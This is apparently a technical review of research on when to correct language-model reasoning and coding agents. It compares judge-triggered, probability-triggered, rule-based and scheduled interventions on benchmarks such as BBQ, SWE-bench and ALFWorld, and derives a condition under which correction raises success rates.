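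By these percentages, the model did best without correction, answering 469 of the 504 items correctly. The self-judged version answered 467 correctly, the version with an independent judge 462 and the scheduled version 449. The gain on ambiguous items was three answers, and it disappeared with the independent judge. This model hardly needed correction, and triggered correction did much less harm than scheduled correction.

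Unexpectedly, the judge also triggered ten times as many corrections per disambiguated item as per ambiguous item (0.60 against 0.06), although stereotypes can most easily influence answers when evidence is missing. It triggered roughly 150 corrections on disambiguated items, but the uncorrected model got only 20 of those items wrong, so most of the corrections almost certainly went to reasoning that would have reached the right answer anyway.

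### The same number of corrections, placed differently

When a schedule calls for one prompt every five steps, the number of prompts a model receives depends on how many steps it takes. Gemma-9B takes fewer than three steps on average and never received a prompt. Llama-8B averages 6.4 steps, received a prompt on 65.5% of disambiguated items, and lost 10.1 points of accuracy on them. A version of Llama trained for longer reasoning received one on 99% of items and lost no accuracy, so how often a model is prompted doesn't fully explain the loss. Still, prompting every *N* steps gives different models different amounts of correction, and a trigger can look good merely because the schedule it is compared with prompts too often.

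To compare designs that corrected at similar rates, Kim and colleagues varied the schedule on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using intervals of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10 steps. The judge-triggered version corrected about as often as the five-step schedule, but was more accurate and less biased on ambiguous items. Only the two-step schedule, which is close to continuous correction, reached higher accuracy, and it corrected about twice as often. The probability trigger had the least bias on ambiguous items while correcting 38.5% of items. The two-step schedule came close, but corrected 95.8% of items.

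The choice of items to correct therefore mattered, at least on this model. The full set of items shows what the choice gained and lost:

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correct, disambiguated | Correct, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.8% | 57.5% |
| Every five steps | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Triggered by a judge | 64.7% | 69.2% |
| Triggered by answer probabilities | 55.4% | 66.5% |

Every correction method raised accuracy on ambiguous items and lowered it on disambiguated ones. The judge-triggered version beat the schedule by 6.4 points on ambiguous items but trailed it by 2.3 points on disambiguated items, where the gpt-4o-mini result was the reverse. It also corrected more often than the schedule, 0.58 times per item against 0.47. Triggering does not guarantee fewer corrections, because how often a trigger fires depends on what the model writes.

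### Evidence that agrees with a stereotype

The probability signal is cheaper than a judge, and its trigger works in exactly the same way. On six open models it gave these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Disambiguated | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −7.0 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-9B | −12.6 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −15.6 | +9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −6.7 | +2.1 |
| Llama-8B | −1.9 | +1.3 |
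| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.1 | +2.9 |

The loss is larger than the gain in every row but the last, where the loss is too small to distinguish from chance.

In two runs by Qwen2.5-7B, correction fixed one wrong answer and replaced one correct answer with a wrong one. In an ambiguous item about social class, the model wrote that a courtroom judge had probably had a formal education, though the context gave no evidence of this. The score was 0.79, the trigger fired, and the model changed its answer from the judge to "can't answer", which was correct. In a disambiguated item about age, the context stated that a son had been caught drinking and driving before. The model repeated this fact, and because "the son" was also the stereotyped answer, the score was 1.00. The correction changed the model's correct answer to "not enough information".

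No threshold can separate these two runs, because the justified step has the higher score. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would remove the useful correction and keep the harmful one. The signal measures how strongly the model prefers the stereotyped answer to "unknown". This preference is always a mistake on ambiguous items, but good reasoning should produce it on half of the disambiguated ones.

In the full data, Kim and colleagues count 3,112 disambiguated answers that the probability trigger changed from right to wrong and 761 that it fixed, a ratio of about four to one. This count probably covers only Qwen2.5-1.5B, because the net loss of 2,351 fits that model's fall in accuracy and the six models together must have lost well over twice as many. Corrections also seem to have interfered with recoveries that would have happened anyway. Among runs whose scores spiked, the share that still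 reached the correct answer fell from 62.9% to 50.6%, though the margin of error is wide.

Calibration could not fix this. On Qwen2.5-7B, the selected and default settings produced identical runs on the held-out items. Both have $k + h = 0.75$, so both fire on a first step that scores above 0.75. Changing the settings also had little effect on how many items the probability trigger corrected. The share stayed between 21.8% and 26.6%, while the judge's share varied from 8.7% to 34.9%.

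The probability signal is also harder to use outside a benchmark, because its formula requires someone to label the stereotyped answer in advance. BBQ comes with such labels, but they were unreliable, and Kim and colleagues had to fix four inconsistencies that hid the stereotyped answer in 17% to 50% of items in the affected categories.

Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, describe a mismatch that causes misses as well as false alarms. Their example is a monitor that looks for reasoning going wrong by adding up

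$$D_t = \log p(w_t) + H_t,$$

where $p(w_t)$ is the probability of the word fragment the model has just chosen and $H_t$ is its uncertainty (entropy) before choosing. Averaged over the model's own choices, $\log p$ is exactly $-H_t$, so $D_t$ averages zero whether the reasoning is sound or not. When a model repeats itself with complete confidence, both terms are close to zero and the monitor has nothing to add up. On artificial sequences, it raised an alarm in 63% of the healthy ones and only 42% of the confident loops. Adding a direct measure of repetition fixed this on the same sequences, which was a change to the measurement and not to the alarm rule alone.

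### Judge calls and lost reasoning steps

Scoring every step with a judge raised model calls per item from 5.1 to 10.1 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 2.7 to 4.5 on Gemma-9B. The schedule needs no judge. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, triggering used extra judge calls and made more corrections, and its only benefit was better accuracy on ambiguous items. The probability signal needs no extra text from the model, but it adds 5.6 to 12.8 passes through the network per item.

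Each correction also takes up one of the model's limited reasoning steps, and a run that reaches the limit ends without an answer. On disambiguated items, the reasoning-trained Llama failed to finish 8.5% of the runs that the probability trigger corrected and 4.5% of the others. The corrected runs may already have been harder, so the corrections may not account for the whole difference. Kim and colleagues leave unfinished runs out of their accuracy figures. Counting those runs as wrong would raise the model's accuracy loss from 0.1 to 2.3 points.

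A seventh open model, a reasoning-trained Qwen, begins every reply with private reasoning. When it acted as its own judge, it reached its length limit before giving a number, so the trigger never fired. A log of corrections would look the same if there had been nothing to correct.

### Timing or content

The triggered prompt named the suspected fault while the scheduled one was general, so timing may not explain the gpt-4o-mini result. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of timing from that of specificity. A targeted prompt on a schedule might have done as little damage as the triggered one.

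*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) does vary timing and content separately, though on a different problem and with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models played students with ADHD in 28-turn conversations, and four LLM judges rated the visible symptoms every four turns. Without correction, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54. Repeating the full description of the student slowed the later decline by 35% on a schedule and 38% when triggered. A short reminder slowed it by 22% on a schedule and 27% when triggered. Neither difference between scheduled and triggered correction is distinguishable from chance. Instructions that a monitor wrote about the particular behaviours that had drifted slowed the decline by 87%.

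This suggests that content could account for much of the advantage in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't prove it. Leins and colleagues tested the specific instructions only with triggered timing, and they used the judges' rating items both to guide those instructions and to measure their success. Drift was also so common in their setting that a trigger had little chance to be selective. The triggered versions with fixed content typically fired at four or five of the five opportunities, while the schedule corrected three times. A trigger can improve on a schedule only if some runs need correcting much more than others, as with gpt-4o-mini, which mostly needed no correction.

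Another way to isolate the effect of timing is to apply the same correction at random moments. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) did this with a small model solving mathematics problems in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*. Their correction returns to an earlier point in the reasoning and regenerates it from there under tighter rules. On the MATH-500 set, accuracy was 54.7% without correction, 56.4% with CUSUM-triggered correction and 54.6% with random correction. However, random correction acted on only 9.4% of runs and triggered correction on 22.6%, so the two differed in frequency as well as timing. On a harder set, Omni-MATH, neither made a measurable difference. *MetaCtrl* (2026), which uses a learned controller to manage a model's reasoning, also favours timing based on the state of the reasoning over fixed schedules.

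A cleaner experiment would test the general and targeted prompts each on a schedule, at random and on a trigger, and include runs with no correction. Each model would need its own schedule, set so that every version makes the same number of corrections per item. Huang (2026) adds in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that such comparisons should match the tokens or time available, because a method that can revisit a mistake has chances to fix it that a single pass does not.

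The experiment should also repeat its runs. Kim and colleagues found that gpt-4o-mini gave different scores to identical requests even at its most deterministic setting, and they sampled each item only once. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, the best result from one set of judge runs did not recur in a second set. The judges could also identify a stretch of an agent's run where there was trouble, but not the moment to step in.

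The choice of models matters as much as the design. The open models in Kim and colleagues' study have at most 9 billion parameters, and gpt-4o-mini dates from 2024. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 answers 100% of BBQ's ambiguous questions correctly and 89.9% of the disambiguated ones. When a question gives enough information to answer, the model is slightly more likely to say "cannot be determined" if the correct answer would confirm a stereotype. Prompting such a model to doubt its assumptions could not improve its accuracy on ambiguous questions and might cause more mistakes on disambiguated ones.

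## Advising a coding agent only when rules detect trouble

Coding agents are a harder test of triggered correction than multiple-choice questions because they work for dozens of steps and bad advice can send them to the wrong part of a project. LivePlan uses fixed rules to decide when a coding agent needs advice and a language model to write it. This system produced the Ansible repair that succeeded after a rule fired at step 22. Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with advice every five steps and with prewritten advice, which gives some idea of how much timing and content each contribute.

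### Separating the judge from the adviser

Several earlier systems use one model both to judge whether an agent is in trouble and to advise it. In SWE-PRM, for example, a language model reviews a coding agent's recent work every five steps and writes feedback. Liu and colleagues argue that the two jobs conflict because a request for corrective advice presupposes that something is wrong, and language models tend to accept a prompt's framing. The adviser may therefore report a problem that doesn't exist and disrupt a run that was going well.

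In SAGE, a model reads a finished run and writes a new plan for a second attempt. In one case, the first attempt had already fixed the bug, but the model had no information about the outcome. Its plan called for changes to a file that didn't exist in the project. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and finished without a patch. Over the full set of tasks, SAGE lowered the success rate of two of the three agents tested.

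A periodic adviser can also give advice too late. In another run, an agent using DeepSeek-V3 received advice every five steps while working on a bug in the Open Library project. After step 5, the adviser recommended more exploration to find the faulty file. At step 10, the agent opened the exact location of the bug. The adviser wrongly concluded that the agent had not found it and recommended exploring further, so the agent spent five more steps without attempting a repair. After step 15, the adviser suggested a patch, but the agent had already decided to finish, and the bug remained.

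Both the adviser and the schedule contributed to this failure. The adviser misjudged the run at step 10, and the schedule left the mistake in place for five steps. Calling the adviser at every step might have let it correct itself sooner, but would have required five times as many calls. LivePlan's rule against finishing without a patch would have blocked the final submission if the agent had still changed nothing.

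### Ten rules, five of which block an action

LivePlan's monitor keeps two summaries of the run. One is a graph of the agent's distinct thoughts and actions, with arrows showing their order, so a repeated action appears as an arrow back to an earlier point. The other is a list of phases: locating the bug, reproducing it, patching the code and validating the patch. Before each proposed action runs, the monitor adds it provisionally to both summaries and checks ten rules.

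| Drift | What sets off the rule | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped phase (3 rules) | Patching before locating the bug, finishing without a patch, or submitting an unvalidated patch | Blocked |
| Oscillation (2 rules) | The same reasoning, or the same cycle of actions, keeps recurring | Blocked |
| Stagnation (4 rules) | Too many steps in a row in any one of the four phases | Allowed, with advice |
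| Repeated action (1 rule) | A return to an earlier action, such as reopening a file | Allowed, with advice |

Skipping a phase can easily produce a wrong patch. A fix that involves several files may need a long search, so when a search runs long, the monitor only adds advice.

A block discards the proposed action and gives the agent advice instead. After five blocks in a row, the next action goes through so that the run cannot stall forever. A persistent agent can therefore still do what the rule forbids. On SWE-bench Pro, the harder of two sets of repair tasks in the study, 34% of finished runs under LivePlan still contained a blocking drift, compared with 56% of unaided runs.

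The agent gets advice every time a rule fires, but the adviser model writes it only if at least five steps have passed since it last did so. Otherwise the agent gets a stock message, such as a reminder that it is repeating itself and should consider whether that helps. This cooldown limits calls to the model but not corrections, whereas the minimum gap in control theory makes the controller wait. When LivePlan calls the adviser, it supplies the issue, the steps since the last trigger, the previous advice and the stock message as a hint. The adviser recommends only a next step, because a long-range plan like SAGE's, if wrong, can mislead the agent for the rest of the run.

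Liu and colleagues set the stagnation limit at seven steps because, in unaided runs, the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 steps when the agent succeeded and 7.61 when it failed. These averages are close, and the rules as a whole don't separate successful runs from failed ones well. On SWE-bench Verified, the easier set, the three agents solved half the tasks unaided on average, yet 78% of their runs contained at least one drift, so at least 28% of runs drifted and still succeeded. Many of LivePlan's alarms are false in this sense, so its value depends on its advice doing little harm to runs that would succeed without it.

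### Success rates, costs and broken runs

Liu and colleagues paired each agent with a stronger adviser and ran it on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per task. The version with stock messages keeps LivePlan's rules but never calls the adviser model.

| Agent and adviser | Unaided | Stock messages | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
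| DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.2-Codex | 21.76% ($0.05) | 25.00% ($0.11) | 28.79% ($0.12) | 34.09% ($0.15) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2-Codex | 13.17% ($0.78) | 18.94% ($0.98) | 26.14% ($0.84) | 28.41% ($1.04) |
| MiniMax-M2.5, MiniMax-M3 | 52.50% ($0.24) | 54.17% ($0.23) | 54.54% ($0.32) | 57.95% ($0.24) |

LivePlan's main benefit is a higher success rate rather than a lower cost. It intervened less often than the schedule, between 1.5 and 3 times per run against 3 to 7, but it cost more per task in two of the three pairings. The adviser accounted for only 1 to 6 cents of this, and the agent's own work for the rest. Liu and colleagues attribute the extra cost to longer successful runs. That fits DeepSeek-V3, whose runs grew from 16 steps unaided to 30, but not Gemini, whose runs shortened from 75 steps to 47 while the agent's own cost rose. The cost per solved task was higher with LivePlan than with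 the schedule for DeepSeek-V3 (44 cents against 42) and Gemini ($3.66 against $3.21), but lower for MiniMax (41 cents against 59).

On SWE-bench Verified, LivePlan raised success from 38.2% to 49.4% with DeepSeek-V3, from 37.8% to 48.4% with Gemini, and from 74.2% to 79.2% with MiniMax. The study did not test a periodic adviser on those tasks.

The lead over periodic advice on SWE-bench Pro comes from breaking fewer runs. These are the changes relative to the unaided agents, added over the three pairings:

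| Method | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 63 | 60 |
| Stock messages | 68 | 44 |
| Advice every five steps | 99 | 44 |
| LivePlan | 92 | 11 |

Periodic advice rescued slightly more runs than LivePlan but lost four times as many. With DeepSeek-V3, periodic advice had a disruption rate of about 28%, compared with less than 4% for LivePlan. This is consistent with a scheduled adviser finding faults in healthy runs.

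Chance also contributes, because an agent can fail on a second attempt even without advice. Between two unaided runs, the outcome changed on 12% to 20% of tasks. On the tasks where it didn't change, LivePlan still did best with every agent, but its lead over periodic advice fell from about 14, 6 and 9 tasks to 7, 1 and 5. The one-task lead was with Gemini, so the evidence that triggered advice beats scheduled advice is weak for that agent.

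Comparing the two reduced versions of LivePlan suggests that the content of the advice mattered more than its timing. Keeping the triggers but replacing the adviser with stock messages lowered success by 9.1, 9.5 and 3.8 points. Keeping the adviser but replacing the triggers with a schedule lowered it by 5.3, 2.3 and 3.4 points. Timing doesn't explain all of the second loss, because without the monitor the system also can't block actions or identify which drift the adviser should address.

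An adviser may be much more useful if it can block actions as well as comment on them. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran a different coding agent, mini-swe-agent, with a GPT-5.2 adviser every five steps. The agent solved 34.0% of tasks when the adviser could only comment, and 42.0% when the adviser could also discard the agent's proposed action. The paper's own system, also called Cadence, keeps the power to discard actions but checks less often while the agent does well. It solved 42.3% of tasks, so adjusting the timing barely changed the success rate, but it used 15% fewer tokens.

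*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that timing matters. It compares rules for consulting a stronger model while keeping the number of consultations similar, at 2.5 to 2.8 per task. On 50 SWE-bench tasks, the success rate was 28.0% with random timing, 41.3% with simple rules (consult at the start, at the end and when progress stalls), and 48.0% with a policy learned from past outcomes. On a more varied set of terminal tasks, the simple rules and the learned policy tied at 34.7%, only four points above random timing. More advice can also make up for poor timing. Consulting at every opportunity gave 34.0% success on SWE-bench with a limit of four consultations per task, and about 55% with a limit of ten.

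### Orderly runs with a wrong diagnosis

LivePlan's rules detect disorderly work, so they miss an agent that locates, patches and tests the wrong function in an orderly way. Wang and colleagues tried LivePlan on 300 tasks, of which 152 failed, and no rule fired in 35 of the failures. Two experts read those 35 runs and found that the agents had changed the wrong code, changed the right code incorrectly, or fixed only part of the problem.

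The rules also depend on recognizing what each action is for. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, advice every five steps beat LivePlan on mini-swe-agent, by 34.0% to 26.7%. On another agent, Moatless, LivePlan did better, by 35.3% to 30.7%. Moatless has eleven tools with defined purposes, while mini-swe-agent does everything through shell commands, which are harder to assign to a phase. Wang and colleagues had to write new rules for Moatless, so changing the agent also means updating the monitor.

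Hard-to-read commands can't be the whole explanation, because LivePlan also did worse than a periodic reviewer on SWE-agent, the framework Liu and colleagues built it for. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan et al., 2026) compared LivePlan with SICA, an overseer that reviews the run on a schedule and decides whether to step in. Both were tested on SWE-bench Verified, with Qwen3-coder as the agent and GPT-5.6 Sol as the adviser. The agent solved 50.2% of the 500 tasks unaided, 61.8% with LivePlan and 67.6% with SICA. A model that reads the run can catch mistakes that no rule describes, but SICA's adviser cost about nine times as much as LivePlan's ($231.71 against $26.10 in total), and the agent used nearly twice as many tokens.

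PAUSE uses a simpler trigger. It interrupts every run once, when the agent first tries to edit the project's source code, whether or not there are signs of trouble. A stronger model then writes a repair plan from what the agent has found so far. This solved 65.0% of the tasks with an adviser cost of $26.13. Its lead over LivePlan is small enough to be due to chance, but the simpler trigger did at least as well as LivePlan's ten rules about the agent's behaviour.

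Visible symptoms may also appear too late. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, cite an analysis of 1,184 failed runs on terminal tasks. Half of the agents had made their decisive error by step 7, and recovery became impossible around step 12, but the first observable failure came only around step 16. A rule that waits for loops or stagnation would often fire after the run was lost. They instead train a small model on finished runs, where the consequences of each action are known, to check every new action before the agent executes it.

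Wink, which Meta uses with its own coding agents, combines a scheduled judge with triggered correction. A model reviews the run in the background every few steps, and the agent receives advice only if the review finds misbehaviour. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent recovered in 91% of conversations with a single intervention. An LLM judged recovery by looking at the next 15 steps, and nobody knows how many agents would have recovered anyway. In a 15-day trial that split live traffic in half, Wink reduced the number of times engineers had to step in by 4.2% and token use by 5.3%. These benefits are more modest, but they were measured against a control group. Because the review runs in the background, its advice sometimes arrived after the agent had recovered.

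### Dependence on a stronger adviser

Liu and colleagues treat a stronger adviser as a prerequisite and tested no other kind. Patel and colleagues did, in a separate experiment that restarted 223 failed runs from a point just before the first edit. All the runs resumed from the same state, so only the added message varied:

| Message to the agent | Failed runs that now succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0% |
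| A prompt to reconsider its reasoning | 5.8% |
| Plan from the agent's own model | 5.4% |
| Plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 9.9% |
| Plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9% |
| Plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.4% |

Advice from the same model barely helped, and poor advice did harm. Among 178 runs that had originally succeeded, 5.6% failed when they resumed without a plan, and the same share failed with a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol. With plans from a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, 14.6% failed.

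This limits where LivePlan's design is useful. An operator whose agent already runs on the best available model has no stronger adviser to call. Stronger agents also tend to gain less. On SWE-bench Pro, LivePlan raised the scores of the two weaker agents by 12 to 15 points and MiniMax's by 5. Cadence raised the score of an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash by 25 points, but that of one using GPT-5-mini by fewer than 5.

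Good advice helps only if the agent acts on it. Ignored instructions were the most common reason for failed recoveries under Wink, at 37%, and the main cause of 58% of the remaining SWE-bench failures under Sowietzki and colleagues' learned policy. Liu and colleagues likewise attribute nearly all of LivePlan's regressions to agents that failed to carry out correct advice. In one case, a MiniMax agent had spent a long time exploring another Ansible issue when a rule fired at step 14. The adviser correctly named all five parts of the repair. The agent began editing, wrongly undid one of the changes at step 56 and submitted an incomplete patch. In a run without advice, the same agent explored until step 24 and then fixed the bug. The alarm was probably false, and it interrupted the agent before it had gathered the information it needed.

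### Holding an agent to a correction

Agents can also stop following advice as a run goes on. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for customer-service agents that diagnoses a failed run and gives the agent guidance for another attempt. In 71% of 173 new attempts, the agent had not yet violated the guidance after five steps. By step 13, that share had fallen below half. The system therefore monitors the new attempt and repeats the correction when the agent strays.

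The monitor has four checks. It looks for repeated calls with identical inputs, for departures from the actions that the diagnosis called for, and for required actions that the agent still hasn't taken. The fourth check, for *intent drift*, produces a score. It converts the agent's goal (the task plus the guidance) and its current action into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how far apart they are. To keep one exploratory step from setting off an alarm, AgentTether smooths the scores with a moving average in which the newest score has a weight of 0.3. In the standard form,

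$$m_t = 0.3\,d_t + 0.7\,m_{t-1},$$

where $d_t$ is the new score and $m_t$ the average.

The threshold depends on the risk of the action: 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.55 for gathering information and 0.50 for everything else. If the moving average starts at 0.2 and every new score is 0.6, the average rises to 0.32, 0.40, 0.46, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.55. A destructive action triggers the alarm at the second high score, an ordinary action at the fourth and gathering information at the sixth. For high-risk actions, a language model must also confirm the drift. Unlike CUSUM, which can add up small excesses indefinitely, a moving average never rises above the highest score that goes into it, so a steady score of 0.45 would never count as drift in an ordinary action.

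This smoothed check runs after a tool returns its result, so a low threshold for destructive actions brings a warning sooner but doesn't stop the first such action. LivePlan, by contrast, checks actions before they run.

An alarm must also pass three guards before AgentTether intervenes. The first requires specific evidence, such as a loop or a confirmed drift, and guidance that applies to it. The second is a cooldown that spaces out interventions and removes duplicates. The third limits the system to the least disruptive response, usually a note attached to the tool's result, and stops interventions once the agent has completed all the required actions.

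Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 123 tasks that an agent using Qwen3.7-max had failed, allowing up to three new attempts at each:

| Tasks repaired | Retail (26) | Airline (14) | Banking (83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attempts without feedback | 23 | 8 | 22 |
| Diagnosis and guidance | 24 | 11 | 39 |
| Diagnosis, guidance and monitoring | 25 | 11 | 49 |

Guidance alone produced most of the improvement. Monitoring made a clear difference only in banking, where the tasks are longest and have the strictest rules. It repaired 13 banking tasks that guidance alone did not, but failed on 3 that guidance alone had repaired. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, monitoring raised the banking repair rate only from 60.5% to 65.1%. Every task in the experiment had already failed once, so the results can't show how often the monitor would disrupt a run that was going well.

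The 13 tasks where interventions helped received an average of 11.3 each across all attempts, compared with 29.3 for the 3 tasks where they hurt. In those three, the monitor kept issuing warnings around an action the task required, and the agent went back to planning instead of carrying it out. The cooldown and the other guards were active throughout.

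## When an accurate failure predictor lowers an agent's success rate

An overseer that steps in during a run may cause it to fail, as AgentTether did in three banking tasks, and these failures can outnumber the runs it saves. Vasudev and colleagues derived a condition under which correction raises an agent's success rate. They tested it with a critic, a small model that predicts whether a run will fail. The critic separated failing runs from successful ones very well on held-out data, but acting on its predictions lowered one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points.

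### Counting rescued and broken runs

Suppose an operator runs $N$ tasks twice, once with the agent alone and once with correction. Each task then belongs to one of four groups:

| | Fails with correction | Succeeds with correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails alone** | $A$ | $C$ (rescued) |
| **Succeeds alone** | $B$ (broken) | $D$ |

The failure rate $p$ of the agent alone, the recovery rate $r$ and the disruption rate $d$ are

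$$p = \frac{A+C}{N}, \qquad r = \frac{C}{A+C}, \qquad d = \frac{B}{B+D}.$$

Correction adds $C$ successes and removes $B$, so the success rate changes by $(C-B)/N$. Since $C = prN$ and $B = (1-p)dN$, this equals

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d.$$

The change is positive when $pr > (1-p)d$. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

An agent that fails less often than this threshold does worse with correction than without it.

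Vasudev and colleagues estimated the rates in a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with an agent running on the model Qwen-3-8B. Alone, the agent failed about 89% of the time. Correction had a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%, so the threshold was $0.56/0.68$, or 82%. The agent failed more often than that, so correction should help slightly. With the same $r$ and $d$, agents with other failure rates would fare very differently:

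| Failure rate alone | Rescued per 100 runs | Broken per 100 runs | Change in success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.3% (pilot) | 10.7 | 6.0 | +4.7 |
| 60% | 7.2 | 22.4 | −15.2 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 33.6 | −28.8 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 44.8 | −42.4 |

An agent that fails 40% of the time would fall from 60% success to about 31%.

The formula only restates the counts for the pilot itself, but applying the pilot's rates to new tasks gives a prediction. On the full set of 202 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed 94% of the time on its own, and the pilot's rates predict a gain of about 8 points. The best variant gained 2.8 points, so the prediction was right that success would rise but overestimated by how much.

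The pilot was also small. Its percentages are consistent with 150 runs (50 tasks, three times each), of which correction rescued 16 and broke 9. If correction were equally likely to rescue or break a run, a split at least this uneven would occur 23% of the time. A 50-task pilot can expose a large loss but can't confirm a small gain, so it suits the main use Vasudev and colleagues recommend, which is finding out when not to intervene. They advise deploying correction only if the failure rate exceeds the threshold by a safety margin.

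### A critic with an AUROC of 0.94

The critic is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from runs on two benchmarks: HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, and GAIA, a set of research tasks for a general assistant. Each step's label was the final outcome of its run.

The critic reached an AUROC of 0.936 on tasks that were not in its training data. AUROC measures accuracy as the probability that the critic gives a randomly chosen failing example a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

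During a run, the critic estimates the risk of failure at each step. If the estimate exceeds 0.6, the system corrects the agent, up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. One form of correction rolls back the latest action and lets the agent try again. The other lets the action stand and adds a general warning that it may lead to failure. Vasudev and colleagues tested each form with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, which makes four variants:

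| Benchmark and agent | Success alone | Success with correction, across the four variants |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
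| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No variant beat the agent alone on HotPotQA or GAIA. The clearest gain on ALFWorld was 2.8 points, for Qwen with warnings based on raw probabilities. Vasudev and colleagues treat this gain only as evidence of direction, because their test could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more.

MiniMax's losses came largely from runs that never finished. On HotPotQA, the share of its runs without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1% with correction. GLM was affected much less. With raw probabilities, it received 2.5 corrections per task, nearly as many as MiniMax, but its success rate with rollback stayed at 70.3%.

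One HotPotQA question asks which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen had the correct answer immediately, but the critic triggered a correction and the agent began to search. The search triggered another correction, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. Another question asks for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. The agent correctly answered "Gweilo", but after three corrections it replied in Chinese characters, which the benchmark marked wrong. Correction also fixed some runs. When asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, the agent first guessed Carter, but after the corrections it did some research and found that Seals had released more.

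All the disruptions on HotPotQA were in tasks that the agent alone solved within its first two steps, so Vasudev and colleagues recommend banning corrections at those steps. A stricter rule, which allowed rollback only after step 5, left Qwen at 53% on HotPotQA, below the 57% it scored alone. On ALFWorld, the same rule removed the gain from warnings and reduced success with rollback to 4.3%, below the unaided 5.8%. The best minimum step depends on the task, because early corrections lowered success on HotPotQA but raised it on ALFWorld.

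Even a neutral interruption can lower an agent's success rate. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) inserted extra exchanges into the agent's history in ALFWorld runs, then resumed the runs from the same state with the same number of actions left. Three neutral exchanges lowered the success rate by 5.6 to 5.9 percentage points, and three failed actions with their error messages lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. A warning that adds nothing useful still takes up space in the history the agent reads before every later action.

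### Why the critic's accuracy did not help

AUROC measures how well a critic ranks examples, but not how often it raises false alarms at a given threshold. In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs with Qwen, the critic was hardly selective, triggering at least three corrections on 78 tasks. The agent alone had solved 58 of the 100, so at least 36 of the tasks it had solved without the critic received three or more corrections.

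Nor did the critic choose its moments much better than chance. Vasudev and colleagues compared several rules for timing rollback with Qwen on HotPotQA:

| When the system corrects | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| When the critic's estimate exceeds 0.6 | 51.0% |
| When the critic's estimate exceeds 0.7 | 54.0% |

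No threshold tested from 0.4 to 0.9 reached the success rate of the agent alone. The 0.6 threshold scored 54.7% in the main experiment, so gaps of a few points here mean little.

A critic can have a high AUROC without detecting when a particular run is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, because most failures come from the harder task. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every run the same score. Over 80,036 coding runs, a predictor of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.945 with no access to the run it was scoring.

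Early in a run, the monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing runs of the same task. In their replays of recorded runs from one model, stopping runs early increased the number of tasks solved on a fixed budget only when this AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Vasudev and colleagues' critic, which they did not test, has an AUROC of 0.936, but that comes from runs on just 21 test tasks, so much of it may reflect which tasks were hard. Knowing which tasks are hard can help an operator decide which ones to give to a stronger model, but it is little help in deciding whether a particular run needs correcting at step 3.

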